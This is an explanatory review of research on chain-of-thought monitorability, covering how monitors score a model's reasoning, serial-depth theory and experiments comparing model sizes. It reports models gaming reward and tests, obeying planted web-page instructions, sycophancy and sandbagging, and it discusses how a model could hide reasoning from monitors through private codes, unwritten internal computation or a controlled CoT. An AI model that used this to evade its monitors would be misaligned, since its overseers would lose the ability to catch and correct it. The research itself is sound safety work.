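# What makes a frontier AI's reasoning monitorable: capability, model size or architecture

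## The question and the explanations on offer

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that an AI model writes before it answers a question, or between one action and the next. It may contain trial calculations, plans, corrections and remarks about the user's instructions. Because most of this text is in ordinary language, a second AI model, called a monitor, can read it and flag signs that the first is cheating, deceiving its user or going beyond its instructions. CoT monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the CoT whether a model's behaviour has a given property, such as cheating.

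Models differ a good deal in how monitorable their reasoning is. One model writes out its intention to rig a coding test before rigging it, while another rigs the test after writing a few bland lines or nothing at all. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the difference to rising capability, arguing that better models need to write less. Others hold that models with equal benchmark scores can differ in monitorability because of their size, pretraining quality, architecture or later training. The answer matters to developers, who are unlikely to give up capability but could build a smaller model, avoid an architecture or change a training method.

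### What the monitor reads

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which yields a base model, and then train it further. For reasoning models, which write long chains of thought (CoTs), this further training uses reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens the behaviour that scored better. The grader usually looks only at the final result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, saw a safety opportunity in this. Because nothing rewards the CoT for looking good, it can contain things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

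A model's chain of thought (CoT) often contains signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploited a flaw in their scoring, or obeyed an instruction planted on a web page, have written "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A developer who catches such a line can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person for review. In almost every setting that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers, monitors that read the CoT did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical to have one frontier agent watch another by reading both its actions and its reasoning text.

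Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, say monitorability requires both a CoT that includes the relevant information and a monitor that understands it. They distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether a CoT records the computation the model performed. In their example, a model that knows 2×2=4 skips that step while doing long multiplication. The CoT is not fully faithful, but any monitor that also knows 2×2=4 can follow it. A monitor can also misjudge a clear CoT, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) counts as a separate failure from missing information and illegible text. It treats missing information as the most acute problem, since a CoT that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help any monitor.

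One model is therefore more monitorable than another if the same monitor judges it more accurately on the same tasks. Testing this requires tasks where the experimenter knows what the monitor should conclude. OpenAI built 13 evaluations for this purpose. Some add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. Others use mathematics problems that only a few methods can solve, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that a grader checks, such as whether a program games its tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead scores the chain of thought itself for legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

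### How researchers score it

The score that OpenAI reports is g-mean², the monitor's true positive rate (TPR) multiplied by its true negative rate (TNR):

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of good cases that it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything catches every cheat but clears no honest run, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25 on average. Some authors report the square root of the score, called g-mean, which is about 0.85 in the first example.

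F1, a more familiar score for classifiers, is less suitable here because it depends on how often the model misbehaves. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on the choice of metric, illustrates this with imaginary models that are equally transparent. For each one, the monitor catches 99% of the bad cases and clears 99% of the good ones. If a model cheats in 90% of its runs, F1 is 0.99. If it cheats in 1% of them, half of the monitor's flags are false alarms and F1 drops to 0.66 (the post prints 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66). F1 would therefore make the model that cheats least look the hardest to monitor, while G-mean² is 0.98 for both.

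G-mean² can also give different monitors the same score. A monitor that catches 64% of bad cases and never raises a false alarm scores 0.64, as does one that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 80% of the rest, but a developer worried about sabotage would not consider them equal.

A fall in the score also does not always mean a fall in monitorability. For the tests that use hints, Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and take the difference in the model's behaviour as the hint's effect. When a hint has no effect, chance still produces a positive difference about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that did not exist. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, G-mean² appeared to drop late in a large RL run because the model had largely stopped responding to the prompt to sandbag. The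 team now uses some of the samples to select problems and the rest to score them. With this method, too few problems qualify from about step 600 onward to give a reliable score, and the apparent drop disappears.

### Why a model writes its reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a readable CoT. One is necessity, meaning that a model cannot do some tasks without writing out its reasoning. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, can take only a limited number of successive computing steps before it produces its next token. For longer chains of steps, it has to use the text as working memory, much as a person needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. If the most dangerous acts require long reasoning, some of that reasoning must therefore appear in the CoT.

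The other reason is propensity. A model may tend to write out its reasoning even on a task it could solve without writing anything. A monitor can use this reasoning, but the tendency is easier to remove than a need to reason in writing. A penalty on long CoTs might remove it, and so might the model's awareness that someone is reading.

Necessity is the stronger protection, but it has gaps, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper. A model could use words in a private sense that no monitor can decode. It could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations, the numerical states inside the network. Some harmful acts may require little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Korbak and colleagues also could not say how much of the monitorability that researchers had observed came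 from necessity and how much from propensity. That uncertainty has since become more of a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor and seems to have a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning", and the cause of this decline is now in dispute.

### Two proxies

Direct tests of monitorability often need examples of misbehaviour, and better-behaved models produce fewer of them. Partly for that reason, researchers also measure two abilities that are related to monitorability but distinct from it.

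No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. Researchers sometimes express it as a no-CoT time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for the hardest tasks that the model solves about half the time in this way. A model with higher no-CoT capability needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. But the measure doesn't show how much reasoning the model actually leaves out, which may be far less than it could. A model with high no-CoT capability would still be easy to monitor if it had a strong habit of writing out its reasoning.

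CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its CoT contains or how it is written. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test suite that pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the suite appeared in March 2026, no frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and models often noted in the CoT that they were failing but continued to fail. GPT-6 Astra has since done much better. The concern is that a model able to shape its CoT on request could also shape it to evade a monitor. But writing in lowercase is very different from concealing a plan, and a model that obeys a user's instructions doesn't necessarily have a reason to hide anything. Low controllability doesn't guarantee that a CoT can be monitored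 either, because training that grades the CoT directly may make it less informative even if the model has no deliberate control over it.

The two proxies, no-CoT reasoning and controllability, do not necessarily change together. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls both imperfect and reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes raise no-CoT reasoning, while RL and training on model-generated data can raise controllability. A study that measures only one proxy can therefore miss changes in the other.

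### Why "capability" is ambiguous here

A capability score is a model's result on a benchmark or an index of benchmarks, and testers normally let the model use its CoT. A model can score higher either by doing more computing before each token, because its network is larger or better trained, or by writing more tokens. Only the second gives a monitor that reads text more to read, because the monitor can't see the computing inside the network.

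So the two routes may push monitorability in opposite directions. The simplest case is a single model run at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how long it thinks in its CoT before answering. More effort generally raises the model's score, and OpenAI found that it also raises monitorability. OpenAI also found that a smaller model at high effort can roughly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. The claim that more capable models are harder to monitor is therefore too imprecise to test until someone specifies where the capability came from.

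Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that developers measure a model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, once with its CoT and once without. They would then compare a new method's gains on both scores with the historical trend. If, to use invented numbers, a 5-point gain with CoT had usually come with a 4-point gain without it, a new architecture that added 5 points with CoT and 12 without would be a warning, because it would mainly have improved the reasoning that no monitor can read. Developers could not detect this from the score with CoT alone.

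### Four explanations

The current debate dates from July 2025, when Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, published a position paper calling CoT monitorability "fragile". They named several threats to it. Scaling up RL might let CoTs drift away from readable English. Training might put pressure on the CoT, either by grading it directly or through side effects of grading the answer. New architectures might reason in activations without needing to verbalise anything. The paper did not list the size of the pretrained network separately, and it became a separate factor in the debate only as later experiments examined it.

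The broadest explanation is general capability. On this account, monitoring gets harder as models improve, because they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and may also become more aware of when someone is monitoring them. Based on its two proxies, OpenAI also expects CoT monitoring to become harder as models scale toward greater intelligence.

A narrower account attributes monitorability to model size and pretraining quality. Larger models do more computation per token, which gives them more room to reason outside the text. For this reason, OpenAI suggested in 2025 that larger models might be less monitorable than smaller ones of equal capability. Pretraining quality is usually measured by perplexity, or how poorly a base model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing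 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity is associated with higher no-CoT capability.

A third explanation is that architecture matters, mainly through serial depth. Serial depth is the number of computing steps, each depending on the last, that a model can take before it must write a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned the necessity argument into a formal measure of this depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), ordinary scaling probably increases serial depth slowly, whereas designs that reason internally could increase it greatly. One design under study, the looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before each token. As Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) point out in *On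 the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, this adds depth without adding parameters.

Finally, the cause may be later training. RL, limits on CoT length, training on text written by other models and direct grading of the CoT can all change what a model writes, so two models built on the same base model could differ greatly in monitorability. Later training can also help, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports experiments that raised monitorability by training for it.

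All four explanations can be true at once, and they are not fully independent. A larger network, pretrained on more and better text, will usually have lower perplexity, higher no-CoT capability and a higher capability score. Whatever left less reasoning in the CoT may therefore also have raised the capability score, without the higher capability being the cause. Developers also tend to change the architecture and later training between generations of models. When a company's new flagship is less monitorable than the old one, all four explanations fit. They do, however, make different predictions about models that match in one respect and differ in another.

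## Theory: how much a network can compute before it writes

Architecture is the explanation with the most theory behind it. A transformer's design determines how many successive steps it can take before it produces a token, so researchers can calculate that number without running the model. The same theory underlies the argument that models need to write down their reasoning on hard tasks.

### From prompt to token

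A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of two-part layers. In the attention part, each position gathers information from itself and earlier positions, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. It adds this token to the text and runs again on the longer text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the equations for each stage.

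Inside the network, information can move up from one layer to the next and forward from an earlier position to a later one, but it can't move down. Layer 40 can't use what layer 41 computed, even at an earlier position. The model keeps its intermediate results for earlier positions, but each layer can use only those from the layer below it. A chain of dependent steps inside the network can therefore cross each layer only once.

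Korbak and colleagues point out that a later layer's result can get back to an earlier layer only through a written token. The model takes its own token as new input, so the first layer can start from a result that the last layer produced. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models choose from a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits. That is enough for a word or a few digits of an intermediate result, but far less than the model's internal vectors hold.

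Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer counts as one step. The model can take 100 sequential steps before it produces a token. If it writes a CoT of 1,000 tokens, it can take up to 100,000 sequential steps, and a monitor that reads the CoT sees a token after every 100. If the developer has the model run 50 of its layers three times, it can take 50 + 3 × 50 = 200 steps before each token, with no added parameters. The monitor then sees a token only after every 200 steps.

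A longer prompt does not have this effect. A prompt of 100,000 tokens gives the network far more to process than a prompt of ten, but the network processes all the positions in parallel, one layer at a time, so it still takes 100 steps.

### What theorists have proved

Most formal results compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits may use majority-vote gates as well as AND, OR and NOT.

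A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no CoT can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming the precision of its arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware, and proved a tighter limit that rules out the majority gates allowed in TC⁰.

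Proving that a particular task lies beyond the limit is harder. The usual example is graph connectivity, such as deciding from a list of roads whether one can drive from one town to another. Most theorists believe this problem is outside TC⁰, but *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls this a common conjecture. As of August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, no one knew whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

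A CoT raises the limit by an amount that depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out this amount for an input of n tokens. With about log n written tokens, a transformer gains little or nothing. With about n, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in. If the CoT's length can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer simulates a simple computer by writing down each of its moves, and it recovers the contents of a memory cell by looking up what it wrote when the simulated computer last visited that cell.

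Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) showed in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, however long the CoT is, raising its length to a slightly higher power, for example from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve problems that they could not solve before. Their proof builds on a theorem about ordinary computers and does not depend on the conjecture about TC⁰. The result applies only when the CoT is at least about as long as the input, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes a few lines after reading a long file.

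All these results concern the worst case, where the network must be right on every input of every length. The positive results also rely on networks that theorists designed by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, used a simplified form of attention and a modified normalisation step. Such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

Real inputs have a limited length, and a fixed number of layers can handle surprisingly long ones. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that solves connectivity for n towns with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. It first records which towns are one road apart, then joins pairs of known routes to find all routes of up to two roads, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 towns and 80 for 2.1 billion.

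The second of these figures shows only that depth would not be the obstacle. For n towns, the design also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace, about 2 million for 128 towns and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Some of its attention also looks ahead in the text, which ordinary text-generating models can't do.

Even so, the result weakens a simple version of the necessity argument. A task that takes a person 100 steps in a row may take a network only a few rounds if it can combine the steps. Theorists believe that some problems don't allow this, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention another that is closer to the concerns of AI safety: planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. The number of layers should constrain a network on such problems.

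### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure sequential computation, because one layer can contain more of it than another and new designs may not have clear layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network's computation into operations that each take at most two numbers. They define a network's depth as the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Opaque serial depth is the longest such path between two points that a person could interpret, such as two CoT tokens.

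Each operation on this measure handles only two numbers, so summing 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds of adding in pairs. A longer prompt therefore does add a little depth, because attention has to sum over more positions. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth at no more than 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the length of the text raises that limit by 20.

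Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes a version with a more specific rule about which tokens count as interpretable. The model must have learned them from human-readable material, the developer must not have added new symbols for the model to think in, and training must not have turned the tokens into a code for the network's internal states. Ordinary RL does not disqualify a token, even if it leaves the CoT unreadable in practice. Redwood accepted this weakness so that developers could calculate the depth before training a model. For a standard transformer the formula is roughly

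depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (the length of each vector) and S is the length of the text in tokens.

The absolute numbers mean little. For the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490, while Redwood calculated 1,954. The figures differ mainly because Redwood lets each operation do more. Both are upper bounds, since finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is impractical. Redwood suggests that developers who keep their designs secret report a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. OpenAI has made a similar comparison between Astra and GPT-4 in the dispute over Astra's architecture.

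Among open-weight models, Redwood found that depth grows roughly as the 0.26th power of the number of parameters used for each token, so a model with ten times as many would have about 1.8 times the depth. If past trends in computing power continue, ordinary scaling would double the depth only every three to four years. A model that instead fed its final vectors back into its first layer for 1,000 steps, without writing tokens, would multiply its depth by 1,000.

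The measure can also overstate how much a model can reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, scores unusually high because every layer repeats a small normalisation routine many times. The routine has no learned parameters and works on only 16 numbers at a time, so it can't reason, but it adds about 12,200 to the model's depth. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition.

### Layers, width, experts and pretraining

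Developers can improve a model in several ways, which have very different effects on its depth. The table applies Redwood's formula to a hypothetical model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens. This model has a depth of about 8,600.

| Change | Parameters | Depth | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many layers | about 2 times | 17,200 | sequential steps |
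| 50 of the layers run three times | unchanged | 17,200 | sequential steps |
| Twice the width | about 4 times | 9,000 | parallel work |
| Twice the text length | unchanged | 8,700 | parallel work |
| More experts, same number used per token | many more | about 8,600 | stored facts |
| Better pretraining | unchanged | 8,600 | knowledge and shortcuts |

A wider network can track more intermediate results at once, but extra width helps much less than extra layers when a task is sequential. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that widening a transformer with a fixed number of layers leaves it within TC⁰, as long as the width grows no faster than a power of the input length. They also trained small transformers to track five objects through a series of shuffles. A network with 6 layers and a width of 512 could follow about 23 shuffles, according to the lines they fitted to the results. Doubling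 the width raised this estimate to about 30, while going from 6 layers to 24 raised it to about 310.

Many frontier models are now mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with ordinary ones. Adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed made the models steadily better at memorising a phone book but not at finding the shortest path through a graph. Models pretrained on real text showed a similar pattern, with clear gains on questions of fact and much smaller ones in mathematics. The models were small by today's standards, and the accompanying proof covers only one-layer networks. Still, the results are a reason not to treat total parameter count as a measure of how much a model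 can reason without writing.

Stored facts affect reasoning. A model that has memorized a result doesn't have to derive it, which leaves room for other steps within the same number of layers.

Better pretraining can have a similar effect by teaching a network shortcuts. In the road example, a 32-layer network that followed one road per layer could trace a route of at most 32 roads. If the same network had learned the doubling method instead, it could handle any route among 128 towns and would need to write much less. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that transformers can learn a general method for connectivity, but only from the right training data.

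Depth therefore can't settle the disagreement about model size. If a company's larger model reasons better without a CoT, the parameter count doesn't show whether it has more layers or uses the same number better. Sequential computation can also increase without adding parameters. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), from Microsoft Research, describes models that ran the same layers an extra time per token. They gained most of the benefit of having twice as many layers, with about 48% fewer parameters than models that actually had them.

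### What an upper limit leaves open

Depth sets an upper limit on a network's sequential computation, but a trained model may do much less. In the shuffling experiment, the networks came fairly close to the theory, needing 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the series, compared with 4 in the best design Merrill and Sabharwal could construct. But each of those networks had trained on 100 million examples of a single task. A general-purpose model has to use the same layers for everything it does, and no theorem shows how efficiently it will use them on a task that was rare in its training data. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, connecting worst-case results with the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

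The limit also doesn't determine what a model writes, since training can make it write less without changing its depth. Researchers have trained models to do several steps of a CoT in one pass through the network, and by Redwood's measure these models have the same depth as before.

Even when a model has to write something, the theory does not guarantee that a monitor will understand it. The theorems treat tokens as arbitrary symbols, so a private code would work as well as English. They also don't distinguish a CoT from any other text. An agent that spends hours on a programming task writes thousands of tokens of code and commands, which could carry its intermediate results. A monitor that sees the agent's actions could still read these tokens, but they might be harder to interpret than a plan in plain words.

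The necessity argument therefore covers only tasks that need more sequential steps than a model can take in one pass, and often only part of such a task. Suppose a programming agent has to write a complicated function that should return 42 on a certain test. Writing the function properly may take a long CoT, but the model could cheat with a single line that returns 42, and it may be able to decide on that line without writing any reasoning. If the CoT does mention the cheat, that is because of the model's propensity to explain itself, and a monitor can infer little from a CoT that doesn't mention it, because the model may have decided to cheat without writing anything down.

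Tasks of this kind become more common as models gain layers, facts and shortcuts. According to the theory, a model with more of any of these could leave more of its reasoning unwritten, but only experiments can show whether it does.

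## Experiments that compare model sizes within one family

Developers often build a model in several sizes. Comparing these sizes is the most direct way to test whether size affects monitorability, because the models share most of their design, training data and later training. But the comparison can't isolate the number of parameters, because larger models usually also have greater serial depth (more layers) and lower perplexity (better text prediction).

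### Early tests with multiple-choice questions

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared models of different sizes at Anthropic, before developers began training models to reason with RL. They prompted chat models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters to think step by step, and compared each model's answer after this reasoning with the answer it gave without reasoning. When the two answers match, the model may have settled on its answer before writing any reasoning, and the text may be a justification added afterwards.

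On seven of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, and on six of the sets it changed its answer more often than any smaller model. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models could not make use of a CoT, since writing one barely improved their scores. In a second test, the models added up 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and they changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sum was easier. The team concluded that faithful reasoning may require a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks.

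Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three families of openly available models and found a flaw in it. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without a CoT, so it appears to ignore its reasoning when it is only guessing. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, measured how often the model still picked the same letter, and divided the test's score by that rate. The small models then no longer looked especially unfaithful.

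The decline at larger sizes remained after the correction in Llama 2, Meta's family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But the corrected measure followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit), and Bentham and colleagues doubted that it measured faithfulness at all. Some of that fit probably comes from the correction itself, because an accurate model still picks the right option when its letter changes, which lowers the rate they divided by. They also found that the decline has no fixed starting size. It began at 13 billion parameters in Anthropic's models, about 1 billion in the Pythia family and somewhere below 7 billion in Llama 2.

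The test has a more basic limit for monitoring, because a chain of thought that had no effect on the answer can still reveal the model's intent to a monitor.

### Tasks that need written steps

More recent evidence suggests the opposite for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models on a puzzle with four letters in four boxes. The model has to track the letters through 2 to 24 swaps and write out the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model relies on what is written, the error carries through to its answer.

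In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the error carried through in 16–18% of runs at 0.6 billion parameters and in 97–100% at 14 billion. The rate also rose with model size in Google's Gemma 3, from 27% to 98%, and in Meta's Llama 3, from 7% to 73%. So on this puzzle, larger models depended more on their CoT.

The puzzle's difficulty explains the difference from the 2023 result. When Xin asked for the answer alone, none of the models that could solve the puzzle in writing beat chance on problems with four or more swaps. With two swaps, accuracy among the fully trained Qwen3 models rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. Larger size had started to make the CoT unnecessary only on the shortest problems, where Xin expects reliance on it to fall eventually.

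Serial depth is probably not what limited these models to four swaps. The six-layer networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained only on shuffling could follow five objects through about 23 shuffles, and the Qwen3 models have many more layers. The Qwen3 models evidently haven't learned an efficient method for this puzzle, which is consistent with the theory because it sets only an upper limit on what a model can compute, and trained models can fall short of it.

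Xin attributes the trend mainly to capability. Across all 25 models, the rate at which errors carried through correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the written steps. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion were about equally accurate, and in both the error carried through 85% of the time. The correlation is partly automatic, because a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an error forward correctly either. When Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been right, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate rose to about 40%, still far below the rate for the largest. Xin tested no model above 14 billion parameters and switched off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning mode, so the experiment shows little about frontier reasoning models.

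### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

None of these experiments used a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025; later published at ICML) added one. The study comprises 13 evaluations in 24 environments, some of which give the model tools.

OpenAI's intervention evaluations are tests with added hints. In its outcome-property evaluations, the monitor predicts what a grader will find. Its process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, which human experts list in advance.

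Some tasks invite cheating or lying, others invite flattery or bias, and a neutral group consists of ordinary work. The neutral tasks will still be usable if models stop misbehaving in tests, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well results on them predict real failures.

OpenAI tested its own reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, and three outside models that expose their full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable, with exceptions. OpenAI's models did very badly on Scruples, a task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

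The scores also depended on the monitor, so a fair comparison of model sizes has to keep the monitor the same. Larger monitors and monitors that reasoned for longer generally made better predictions about GPT-5 Thinking. With o4-mini, extra reasoning by the monitor helped more when the monitor could read the CoT than when it saw only actions and answers.

Monitorability rose with the model's reasoning effort, but RL had little effect on it. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two runs and that much more RL could still reduce monitorability.

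### A smaller model that thinks for longer

To study size, OpenAI trained a separate family of models in which the largest used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The larger models were both deeper and wider. OpenAI then trained each model with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

OpenAI ran every model at a range of reasoning efforts and plotted g-mean² against average pass rate on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and CodeForces (programming contests). The models' curves overlap because a large model that thinks briefly can have the same pass rate as a small one that thinks at length. Where the measured pass rates didn't match, the team interpolated between neighbouring effort levels. At the same pass rate, the smaller model at higher effort was generally easier to monitor than the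 larger one at low effort.

The price is computation. A token from a small model costs less, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the small model has to write many more of them. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the choice:

| Choice | Parameters | CoT tokens | Relative computation | Pass rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 100 billion | 2,000 | 1 | 70% | 0.50 |
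| Large model, more effort | 100 billion | 4,000 | 2 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Small model, high effort | 10 billion | 40,000 | 2 | 70% | 0.70 |

Replacing the large model at low effort with the small one keeps the pass rate at 70% and doubles the computation. Using that extra computation to let the large model think for longer instead would add three points to the pass rate but only 0.05 to g-mean². OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation the small model needs at equal capability and the capability lost at equal computation. It describes the second exchange as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability". Its announcement shows the gaps and the computing multiples on a chart but gives no overall figure for either. OpenAI also left out waiting time, which could matter to users if the smaller model has to write a very long CoT.

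OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher effort can replace a large model at low effort. But a developer who needs the largest model's best score may have no smaller model that can reach it at any effort.

If capability means a model's score at its current setting, the result counts against the simplest version of the capability explanation, which implies that models with equal scores should be equally easy to monitor. But someone who favours that explanation can reply that capability means the best score a model can reach. The large model could have scored higher by thinking for longer, while the small one may have had little left to gain. By that definition, OpenAI compared a more capable model with a less capable one, and the more capable one was harder to monitor.

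The matching also relied on only three benchmarks, which resemble the tasks in the RL training, and OpenAI warns that the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar tasks. A model with 100 times the pretraining may know much more about other subjects while scoring the same on these benchmarks. OpenAI also trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability was far from the trend, which may be due to chance variation between training runs.

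OpenAI's scores may also be biased against larger models. OpenAI calculated them before April 2026, when Guan and colleagues tightened their method for excluding hints that had no real effect. If larger models respond less to hints, the old method would have lowered their scores more than those of smaller models. Guan and colleagues recalculated the scores in OpenAI's system cards and one evaluation from an RL run, but their post does not include a recalculated size comparison.

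### Size or length?

When the two models' pass rates are matched, their CoTs almost certainly differ in length, because the large model reaches the same score with less writing. OpenAI had already found that a single model becomes easier to monitor as it writes more, so size might have no effect of its own. If the large model wrote as much as the small one, it might be just as easy to monitor, though far more expensive to run.

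OpenAI's experiments with follow-up questions suggest that the amount of text affects monitorability. After a model had answered, the team asked it a question, such as whether it had used the hint or done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the CoT from its reply. Monitoring generally improved, particularly for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time, and it improved further when the team repeated the question. The model and its original behaviour were unchanged, so the gain came from the additional text. But that text directly addressed what the monitor was checking for, so the experiment doesn't show that longer reasoning of any kind would have the same effect.

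There is also evidence that token count is not the whole explanation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines methods that train models to write shorter CoTs and finds that they mostly preserved monitorability. In one example, a CoT became about 70% shorter and was no harder to monitor. Where monitorability fell, the size of the drop depended on how much shorter the CoTs had become relative to the original model's, not on their absolute length. A model could write longer CoTs than another and still be much less monitorable.

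One way to reconcile these findings is that monitoring depends on whether the CoT contains the relevant steps, regardless of its length. A model can drop repetition and double-checking without hiding important steps, but if it leaves out the sentence about using a hint, a monitor will miss that the hint was used. A larger network can leave out steps that a smaller one has to write. On this view, the CoTs in OpenAI's family are shorter partly because some reasoning has moved inside the network, and making a large model write more would help only if it restored the missing steps.

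OpenAI's comparison can't test this directly. If the models were matched on CoT length instead, the larger one would usually have a higher pass rate. An experimenter who can adjust only model size and reasoning effort generally can't match both CoT length and pass rate.

### Other developers' models

Results from other model families don't clearly repeat OpenAI's. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. It added cues to exam questions and used a DeepSeek model as the monitor. Before any special training, the smallest and largest models both had a G-mean of 35%.

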